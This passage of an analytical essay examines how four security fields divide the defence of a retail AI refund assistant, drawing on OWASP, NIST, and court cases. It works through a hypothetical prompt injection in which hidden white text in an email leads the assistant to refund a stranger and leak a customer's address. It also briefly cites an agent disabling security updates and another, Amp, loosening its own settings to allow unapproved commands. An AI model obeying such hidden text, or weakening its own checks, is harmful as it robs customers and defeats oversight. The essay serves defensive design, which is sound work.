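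AP2 doesn't specify who should bear that loss, though one of its stated aims is to help payment networks establish accountability and liability. Its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, but version 0.2 leaves dispute resolution to others. According to the summary in *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version included an illustrative table of who would be liable in cases like a stolen account or a wrong choice by the agent. An example in a technical specification doesn't bind a bank or a court, so the outcome will depend on the card network's rules, the parties' contracts and the law where the customer lives.

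There is a good argument for making an agent's maker pay for the losses when the agent stays within its approved limits but follows hidden instructions in text it reads. The maker chose the model and its defences, and can spread the losses across millions of users. It also has the logs that could show what the agent read. But customers might then take less care over the limits they approve, and some would falsely blame the agent for purchases they regretted. Makers would probably respond by lowering spending limits or asking for approval more often. A reasonable compromise might be to hold the maker liable only if its logs show that outside text changed the purchase, and to require it to keep those logs and hand them over.

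One complaint about an overpriced kettle doesn't prove that the customer's AI agent was manipulated. But if 300 customers' agents buy the same kettle from a seller who opened last week, and most of those customers ask for refunds, the payment network has good reason to hold the seller's payments and examine the product page.

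## Where do the four fields overlap and conflict?

The four fields often have different requirements for the same system. For example, a payment network can recognise a dishonest seller only by comparing many customers' purchases, but the people who protect those customers' data would rather keep the records separate. Teams in the four fields also duplicate some controls and leave others for one another to build.

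### One wrong refund and four teams

Suppose the retailer launched its assistant with a shared service account and no check on who owns an order. Somebody opens a new account and emails to say that the kettle from order 1182 arrived cracked. The order belongs to customer 902. In white text at the bottom of the email, the sender claims that the order has moved to their account and asks for the refund as a gift voucher.

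The assistant opens order 1182, which puts customer 902's name and address into its context, and requests a $62 voucher. The payment system accepts the shared credential and issues the voucher. The assistant's reply confirms the voucher and repeats the delivery address. The sender spends the voucher within ten minutes. Nobody notices until the following Monday, when customer 902 tries to return the kettle and learns that the retailer has already refunded it.

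| Field | What its team sees | What it records | What it does | What it might leave to another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application security | Hidden text that changed a tool call | The full context, the model's output and the tool call | Adds an ownership check and saves the email as a test | Catching wrong refunds |
| Identity management | A valid credential that opened a stranger's order | Which program acted, and for whom | Replaces the shared credential with tokens for one customer | Checking that the model asks for the right order |
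| Data governance | Customer 902's address in a stranger's inbox | Whose data went where | Decides whether to tell customer 902 and the regulator | Checking what the assistant writes in its replies |
| Fraud prevention | A new account that spent a voucher within minutes | The account, device, voucher and loss | Closes the account and looks for linked ones | Checking that the sender owns the order |

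The first and last rows show how the refund got through. The application security team knew the ownership check was missing but expected the fraud team to catch wrong refunds. The fraud team reviewed only refunds above $100 and assumed the software checked ownership. To close this gap, the retailer could make one team responsible for the rule that only the buyer gets the refund, and have that team regularly test whether the rule can be bypassed.

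After the incident, the teams may make the opposite mistake and build the same control several times:

| Control | Who might build it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership check | Application security in the monitor, identity management in the token, data governance in retrieval | All three rely on the same faulty customer table |
| Refund limit | Application security per refund, identity management per token, fraud prevention per card | Staff raise one limit, and another still blocks the refund |
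| Human review | Identity management for approval, fraud prevention for suspicious claims | Each reviewer assumes the other has read the email |
| Log | All four | The retailer has four copies of each email to protect and delete |

Some duplication is useful. If each of the three ownership checks misses one false claim in 100, and the misses are independent, only one false claim in a million gets past all three. But if the checks all use the same table to match email addresses to accounts, an error in that table makes all three fail. A thief who had taken over customer 902's mailbox would also pass all three.

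### Keeping logs and deleting them

The white text is the best evidence of how the attack worked, so the application security team wants to log the whole email, as David C suggests. But the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose for processing it requires, and customers' emails are full of addresses and other private details.

A court can override the balance a company chooses between keeping and deleting data. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted those conversations as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In January 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users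 wanted to delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws.

On 13 May the judge ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). In June a district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they may have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of a few users, but the order covered everyone on the consumer plans.

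It also covered most companies that rented OpenAI's models. If the retailer had been one of them and had deleted customer 881's email that summer, OpenAI might still have had a copy. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions, which included Enterprise and Edu plans and business customers with "zero data retention", whose prompts OpenAI never stores. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

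OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the news organisations. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to preserve the output of certain accounts and keep the older data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later fought an order to produce those 20 million, but Stein upheld it in January 2026. In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New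 York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court for sanctions against OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, that deletions continued after the preservation order, and that it removed so much from the 20 million logs that the sample was "unusable". In August OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists court orders from August and October but none on sanctions. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the main copyright question was still undecided in early November.

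OpenAI has since lost a similar argument in lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A US judge ordered the release of related ChatGPT conversations with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Because courts can order disclosure, a company that keeps logs for security can't promise that only its security team will read them.

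The retailer can design its records to avoid much of this conflict, because the teams don't all need the same information. It could keep the full text of emails for 30 days in storage that only security staff can open. It could keep a separate log for longer, containing order numbers, amounts, account numbers and the monitor's decisions, which is enough for accounting and most fraud checks. When staff open an investigation, they would copy the relevant emails into a separate file with its own deletion date. With 10,000 claims a month, the 30-day storage would hold about 10,000 emails at any time, compared with 120,000 if the retailer kept them for a year.

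In the order 1182 case, customer 902 complained after a week, so the email would still be in the logs. If the complaint had come after six weeks, the retailer could still see that it had paid the wrong person, but not how the email had manipulated the assistant. Keeping logs longer would help with problems discovered late but expose more customers if somebody stole the logs, so the retailer has to decide which matters more. No design would exempt it from a court order, either. Storing no logs is the surest protection, but the security team would then have no evidence to investigate.

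### Blocking bots and admitting customers' agents

Fraud teams block automated visitors because criminals use bots to test stolen cards and open fake accounts. But some automated visitors are now AI agents shopping on behalf of real customers.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the leading US case on this. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

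Amazon tried to stop Perplexity's Comet assistant with technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which the Ninth Circuit appeals court put on hold while it reviewed the case, according to Retail Insight Network.

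On 4 August the appeals court lifted the injunction. The decision depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains the court's reasoning. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so it is the user who "accesses" them, with the assistant's help, and not Perplexity. The assistant can't be what gains access either, because the law is about access by a person. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

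Amazon tried again, and on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under this law and its Californian equivalent. It expressly left open other claims, such as those based on tort law, and did not order Amazon to admit agents.

The ruling may also make work harder for fraud and identity teams. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents visit. If a company follows this advice, its agent can work through the customer's browser, network address and signed-in session, so an online shop has trouble telling the agent from the customer. The court treated the user as the one gaining access, whereas identity specialists want logs that distinguish the user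 from the agent.

The retailer could compromise by letting any agent browse but accepting a purchase without further checks only if the agent identifies itself and carries signed proof of what the customer allowed. Otherwise, it could ask the customer to confirm the purchase directly. This would add a step for honest customers whose agents don't support these standards. The retailer also has to give reasonable treatment to agents that identify themselves, because developers who expect their agents to be blocked have a reason to disguise them.

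Such standards let a retailer identify an agent and whom it represents, but they don't settle whether a shop should have to admit an agent it doesn't want. An agent that ignores adverts and compares prices may help its user but hurt the shop. The appeals court gave considerable weight to the user's side, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", though a shop that has lost money to disguised bots may disagree.

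### Linking accounts and keeping customers apart

The fraud team has to compare customers' cards and devices to find the ring of forty accounts, while the identity and data governance teams try to keep customers' data separate by giving the assistant a separate token and a fresh context for each customer.

A company that fails to link accounts may not notice when a banned user returns. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI discovered the person's second account only after police released the attacker's name, according to Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Better linking might have revealed that account sooner, but it is unknown whether this would have prevented the attack. OpenAI said the first account had shown no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold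 for telling the police, and it promised to improve its detection of people who evade bans.

OpenAI does link accounts in other cases. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a "cluster" of accounts that the company said belonged to a pro-Russia influence operation.

The GDPR treats fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. It doesn't specify how much card sharing makes it necessary to link accounts. If the retailer also has 600 couples who each share a card between two accounts, a rule that flags any card on two accounts would catch the ring's forty accounts and 1,200 honest ones. Because the ring uses only three cards, a rule that flags cards on more than five accounts would still catch it and would spare the couples. But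 the ring could evade that rule by spreading its accounts over 20 cards, with two accounts on each.

A separate system can remove the conflict with isolation by doing the linking and telling the assistant only whether to continue or pass the claim to a clerk. The assistant never receives information about who else uses the card, so no email can trick it into revealing that. The linking system can also match codes instead of card numbers. It uses a secret key to convert each number into a code, and the same card always produces the same code. Someone who steals the codes without the key can see that two accounts share a card but can't work out its number.

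The clerk may need the real details, though, to tell a couple from a fraud ring, and the retailer still has to treat the codes as personal data because it can match them to customers. To enforce a ban, the retailer also has to keep some record of the banned person. If it deleted everything about the sender of the order 1182 email on request, that person could return the next day with the same card and phone. Keeping only the codes, for perhaps a year, would be less intrusive. The retailer's managers still have to decide how many honest customers to track to catch a few dishonest ones, and for how long.

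### Secret rules and a customer's right to reasons

Security researchers generally want companies to disclose flaws once a fix is available, but fraud teams prefer to say little about how they detect fraud, because many of their rules stop working once people know them. If the retailer told a refused customer that the limit was five claims per card, the ring would know it needed only eight cards for all forty accounts.

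Secrecy helps less against attacks on models. Hiding how the MELON defence worked lowered the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, but most still succeeded.

When a company bans an honest customer by mistake and keeps the reason secret, the customer can't point out what the reviewer got wrong. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Account Suspension Appeal*, describes a student who lost access in June and appealed for days without an answer. The student says that other users suspended at about the same time received emails admitting that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts by mistake. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support worker tells a user that specialists have already reviewed the case, and that support can't reverse a final decision or start a second review. Two complaints don't show how common such mistakes are.

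Under the EU's GDPR, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. Losing an account that they need for work might be serious enough, but a refused $62 refund may not be. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check used their data. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

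The retailer could follow the same pattern without waiting for a lawsuit. It could tell a refused customer, "This card is connected to several recent claims," without revealing the limit, and let a clerk who hadn't made the first decision see the full rule and the evidence. The customer could then explain that their partner uses the same card. But a fraudster would also learn that the retailer compares cards, and each appeal would take up the clerk's time.

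The retailer can also reduce its need for secrets by relying on rules it can publish, such as refunding only the buyer, because knowing that rule doesn't help anyone break it. The more fraud such checks prevent, the fewer customers the retailer has to judge by hidden signals. For the remaining customers, it has to choose between more fraud and less complete explanations.

### Tolerated losses and rules without exceptions

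For the fraud team, the $62 refund on order 1182 is a small loss. The retailer already loses about $3,000 a month to false claims, so this refund adds about 2%. Card networks also tolerate some fraud.

Data protection law makes no such allowance. Because the assistant sent customer 902's address to a stranger, the GDPR would require the retailer to document the breach, however small. The retailer would also have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The application security team also objects, because the same email may work again.

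The teams can resolve part of this by applying different standards to different harms. The retailer can accept some false claims about cracked kettles, because it loses only its own money and can estimate how much. It shouldn't apply the same reasoning to customers' addresses, because it would be accepting a risk on the customers' behalf.

A rule without exceptions also has to be one that ordinary code can enforce. A short program can ensure that the payment system never refunds an order to anyone but its buyer, but nobody can guarantee that the assistant will never obey hidden text. Code can also protect the address in the reply. The model writes a placeholder, and the software fills it in from the sender's own account, so the model doesn't need to see any address.

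But such rules also refuse honest people, such as someone who received a cracked kettle as a wedding present and so isn't the buyer. If 1% of the 10,000 monthly claims come from people like that, a clerk has to handle 100 extra cases. At five minutes each, they take a little over eight hours a month, which seems a reasonable amount of work to prevent this kind of theft.

The choice is harder if the ownership check stops working. The assistant could keep paying small refunds so that customers don't have to wait, or stop until the check is working again. At 10,000 refunds a month, an hour's pause would delay about 14 customers. If the assistant kept paying, an attacker who could crash the check could steal refunds whenever they chose. The retailer should pause refunds, and its managers should agree on this before the first outage, when the customer service team will be asking for an exception.

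## Should AI security be a discipline of its own?

The retailer has four teams that each protect part of its assistant. It could hire a fifth team for AI security or train the four it has. Governments and volunteer groups that write security standards face a similar choice.

### The case for using existing frameworks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that an AI system is fundamentally an IT system that runs on software and hardware and communicates over networks, so it faces many of the same threats as other IT systems. Keeping those frameworks lets organisations apply methods their staff already know, such as access management and incident response.

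Two recent incidents support this view, since preventing them required no understanding of language models. In one, LiteLLM's staff forgot to revoke a key. In the other, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from Drift's customers.

But the agencies acknowledge that tools for securing agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. Some of the risks they describe involve no attacker. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies say that, for now, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The retailer's assistant probably wouldn't qualify, because it pays out money and reads customers' addresses.

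### The responses to NIST's inquiry

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) invited comments on three groups of risks: hostile input, such as indirect prompt injection; poisoned models; and models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, for example by pursuing a badly specified goal.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that AI agents bring novel threats and that security concerns are holding back their adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting.

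*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed the more than 80 substantive filings. The most common request, made by Amazon, Microsoft and others, was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. The filings also described agents as categorically different from ordinary software, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and long series of actions. These positions are compatible, since agents can differ from ordinary software and still need ordinary access tokens.

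*Agent Security RFI*, a filing by the think tank CNAS, makes a stronger case for new methods. Traditional software carries out predefined instructions, but an agent chooses its own actions, so an organisation has to trust its judgement too. A reference monitor reduces that need, for example by checking who owns an order, but the retailer still has to trust the model or a clerk to judge whether a complaint about a cracked kettle is believable.

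Anthropic and Microsoft both said that US federal rules on security incidents don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, the refund assistant might misread an honest email and refund a customer for the wrong order. Nobody broke in and every credential was valid, so a company that defines incidents as break-ins might never investigate.

Many of the filers sell security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several identity companies, for instance, want NIST to build on their own approaches to agent identity. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the design NIST chooses could become a barrier to competitors. Even a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once courts, government buyers and insurers rely on it.

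### OWASP's ten risks

Incident records could show what kind of expertise companies need most. On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the first to use such records. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement.

According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

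Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third time, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. This is possible because the vote makes up 75% of the total score and incidents make up 25%. For example, a hypothetical risk that scores 100 in the vote and 10 on incidents would total 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10, or 77.5, and rank above a risk that scores 75 on both.

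OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice attacks or didn't disclose them. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because a high count would have justified first place too. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences, are better evidence that prompt injection deserves its rank.

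Uneven reporting can make the less common of two risks look more common. Suppose there are 2,000 successful prompt injections and 500 harmful wrong answers in one year. If 1% of the injections and 20% of the wrong answers reach a database, it will contain 20 injections and 100 wrong answers, so prompt injection will look a fifth as common as wrong answers when it was four times as common. Nobody can correct for this without knowing the reporting rates, which are unknown. The 1,075 incidents that OWASP couldn't classify may add to the distortion if vague reports are more often about one kind of risk.

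The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which means wrong or misleading output that a person or program relies on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh. Wrong answers may be over-reported because they are easy to notice. But security practitioners may also underrate a failure that doesn't require an attacker, because they are used to thinking about attackers.

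### How well the four fields cover the list

The table follows the order in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP. Excessive agency means giving an agent more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Hidden context exposure means leaking system prompts and other text that users aren't meant to see. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, and retrieval software compares them to find relevant passages. Improper output handling means passing unchecked model output to another program.

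The marks are a judgement and are not part of OWASP's list. "Covered" means the field has a dependable control for its share of the risk, and "partly" means the field can make the harm rarer or smaller.

| Risk | Application security | Identity management | Data governance | Fraud prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Partly: a monitor limits the damage, but the model can still be fooled | Partly: narrow tokens limit what a fooled model can reach | Partly: labels can stop untrusted text from triggering payments, but need exceptions | Partly: finds repeated attempts, but may miss the first |
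| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Partly: closes known leak routes, such as links | Partly: controls who can open a record, not what the model repeats | Partly: protects stored files, but can't delete an email from the weights | Partly: can notice mass copying, but not one leaked address |
| 3. Excessive agency | Partly: fixed rules suit refunds better than open-ended work | Covered: tokens can leave out permissions the agent doesn't need | Partly: can block a leak, but not a mistaken refund | Partly: limits on repeated actions reduce losses |
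| 4. Supply chain | Partly: hashes reveal altered files, not harmful originals | Partly: narrow publishing keys are less useful to thieves | Partly: records show where data came from, not that it is safe | Uncovered: a malicious package needs no customer account |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Partly: tests find a backdoor only if someone tries its trigger | Partly: limits who can edit datasets, but customers still write the emails | Partly: shows which models to retrain after a discovery | Partly: can link the accounts that sent poisoned emails |
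| 6. Unbounded consumption | Covered: code can cap spending and the number of steps | Partly: restricting a key to known servers hinders thieves | Uncovered: access rules for data don't limit computing costs | Partly: finds linked accounts, but can miss copying hidden in normal traffic |
| 7. Misinformation | Partly: code can check a price, but not most advice | Uncovered: a valid token doesn't make an answer true | Partly: current, accurate sources reduce errors | Uncovered: looks for dishonest people, not honest mistakes |
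| 8. Hidden context exposure | Covered: access rules can be in code instead of the prompt | Covered: software can use keys without showing them to the model | Partly: can keep confidential files out, but the model needs some instructions | Partly: can hide its own limits, but not the refund rules in the prompt |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Partly: can limit who adds text, but not how well planted text matches a search | Partly: checks who is searching, but shared results can hint at others' files | Covered: separate indexes keep customers' data apart | Uncovered: examines accounts, not search results |
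| 10. Improper output handling | Covered: programs can treat the output as plain text | Partly: fewer rights mean less damage if the output runs as code | Partly: scanners catch some secrets in the output | Uncovered: the fault is in the software, not an account |

Only six of the 40 combinations are covered, and 28 are partly covered. Excessive agency is the only one of OWASP's top five risks that any field fully covers, and no field fully covers misinformation. Partial controls can still work well together. For example, an ownership check, a narrow token and a limit on claims per card would leave a prompt injection attacker with little to gain from the refund assistant. Misinformation is harder to contain because two of the fields have no controls for it.

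Marking a risk as "covered" can also leave problems for somebody else. For example, an attacker can use up a spending cap to shut the assistant down. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), many attacks on embeddings work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions, so a prompt filter wouldn't stop them.

### What remains for machine-learning research

Some of the remaining work requires inspecting or changing the model itself. Researchers still need reliable ways to make models distinguish instructions from data, to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, and to remove a person's details from the weights without full retraining. People who manage keys and firewalls can't solve these problems, though they can limit the consequences.

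Models also need to make fewer mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Princeton researchers argued in their filing to NIST that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. For the retailer's 10,000 monthly refunds, 99.9% would mean ten errors a month, and 99.999% about one every ten months. A monitor would catch some of these errors, such as a wrong amount, but not a refund issued to somebody who wanted a replacement.

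Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from both attacks and mistakes. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency by the damaging action, regardless of what caused the model to malfunction. The $200 refund limit applies whether the agent misreads a message or follows a hidden instruction.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with relying on such limits. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on every run. He would rather have systems detect failures quickly and repair themselves, which requires giving AI more freedom to act. This makes sense for faults that a company can reverse, such as a broken web page, but is less convincing for payments and leaked addresses, where the first failure already does harm. An agent free to repair its own security could also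 weaken it, as Amp did when it changed its settings to allow unapproved commands.

### How standards divide the work

OWASP's Top 10 lists which risks to look for, and its verification standard, the AISVS, sets out what to test. OWASP modelled the AISVS on its older standard for web applications. About half of the AISVS's 12 chapters cover familiar subjects such as access control and logging, and the rest cover subjects such as training data and agents' memory.

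Each of the 191 requirements belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle personal data or deal with customers, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other valuable targets. The retailer should therefore aim for level 2. The AISVS leaves governance and risk assessment methods to other frameworks, so it can help the retailer test an ownership check but not decide how much fraud to tolerate.

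OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for agents, which treats the model as an actor with tools and memory. The list for language models treats it as a component of an application. The refund assistant fits both descriptions, so its developers need to read both lists. In September, OWASP (2026) added the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing rules while an agent runs and was donated by another group.

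OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, which makes it much easier for staff who already use one of those frameworks to add AI to their security programme. But a link to a control doesn't show how well the control works. An auditor could tick "input validation" for prompt injection even if a retailer's only protection was a list of forbidden phrases.

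NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. It plans five overlays, covering language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. On 20 October it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

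None of the five overlays was finished at that point. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers only predictive AI, so the retailer has little more than a short draft description of what an overlay for its assistant would contain. This weakens the case for absorption in practice. The six agencies can reasonably tell organisations to use established frameworks, but one of the main frameworks doesn't yet have an overlay for agents.

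### Who is responsible inside a company?

There is little public evidence about which department is usually responsible for AI security. The six agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but they don't name a department. OWASP's *General controls* recommends including the whole life of an AI system in the organisation's security programme, which suggests the existing head of security should be responsible.

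Ownership matters most when a failure involves several parts of a system. The agencies describe a group of agents that together approve a wrong payment. One agent makes the plan, another retrieves the data and a third carries out the action, and incomplete logs make it hard to tell which caused the error. If a different team owns each agent, each team can reasonably suspect that another team's agent was at fault.

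A separate AI security department would probably do more harm than good at a company the size of the retailer. It would need access to the same keys, logs and payment rules as the four existing teams, and those teams might assume it was handling everything involving the assistant. The retailer could instead give the head of security overall responsibility, make one person responsible for each of OWASP's ten risks, and hire or train somebody who understands how models fail. Misinformation most needs a named owner, because security teams may not see a wrong answer as their problem when no attacker caused it. A company that trains its own models has a better reason to employ a specialist team, because it can change the weights and has to protect them.
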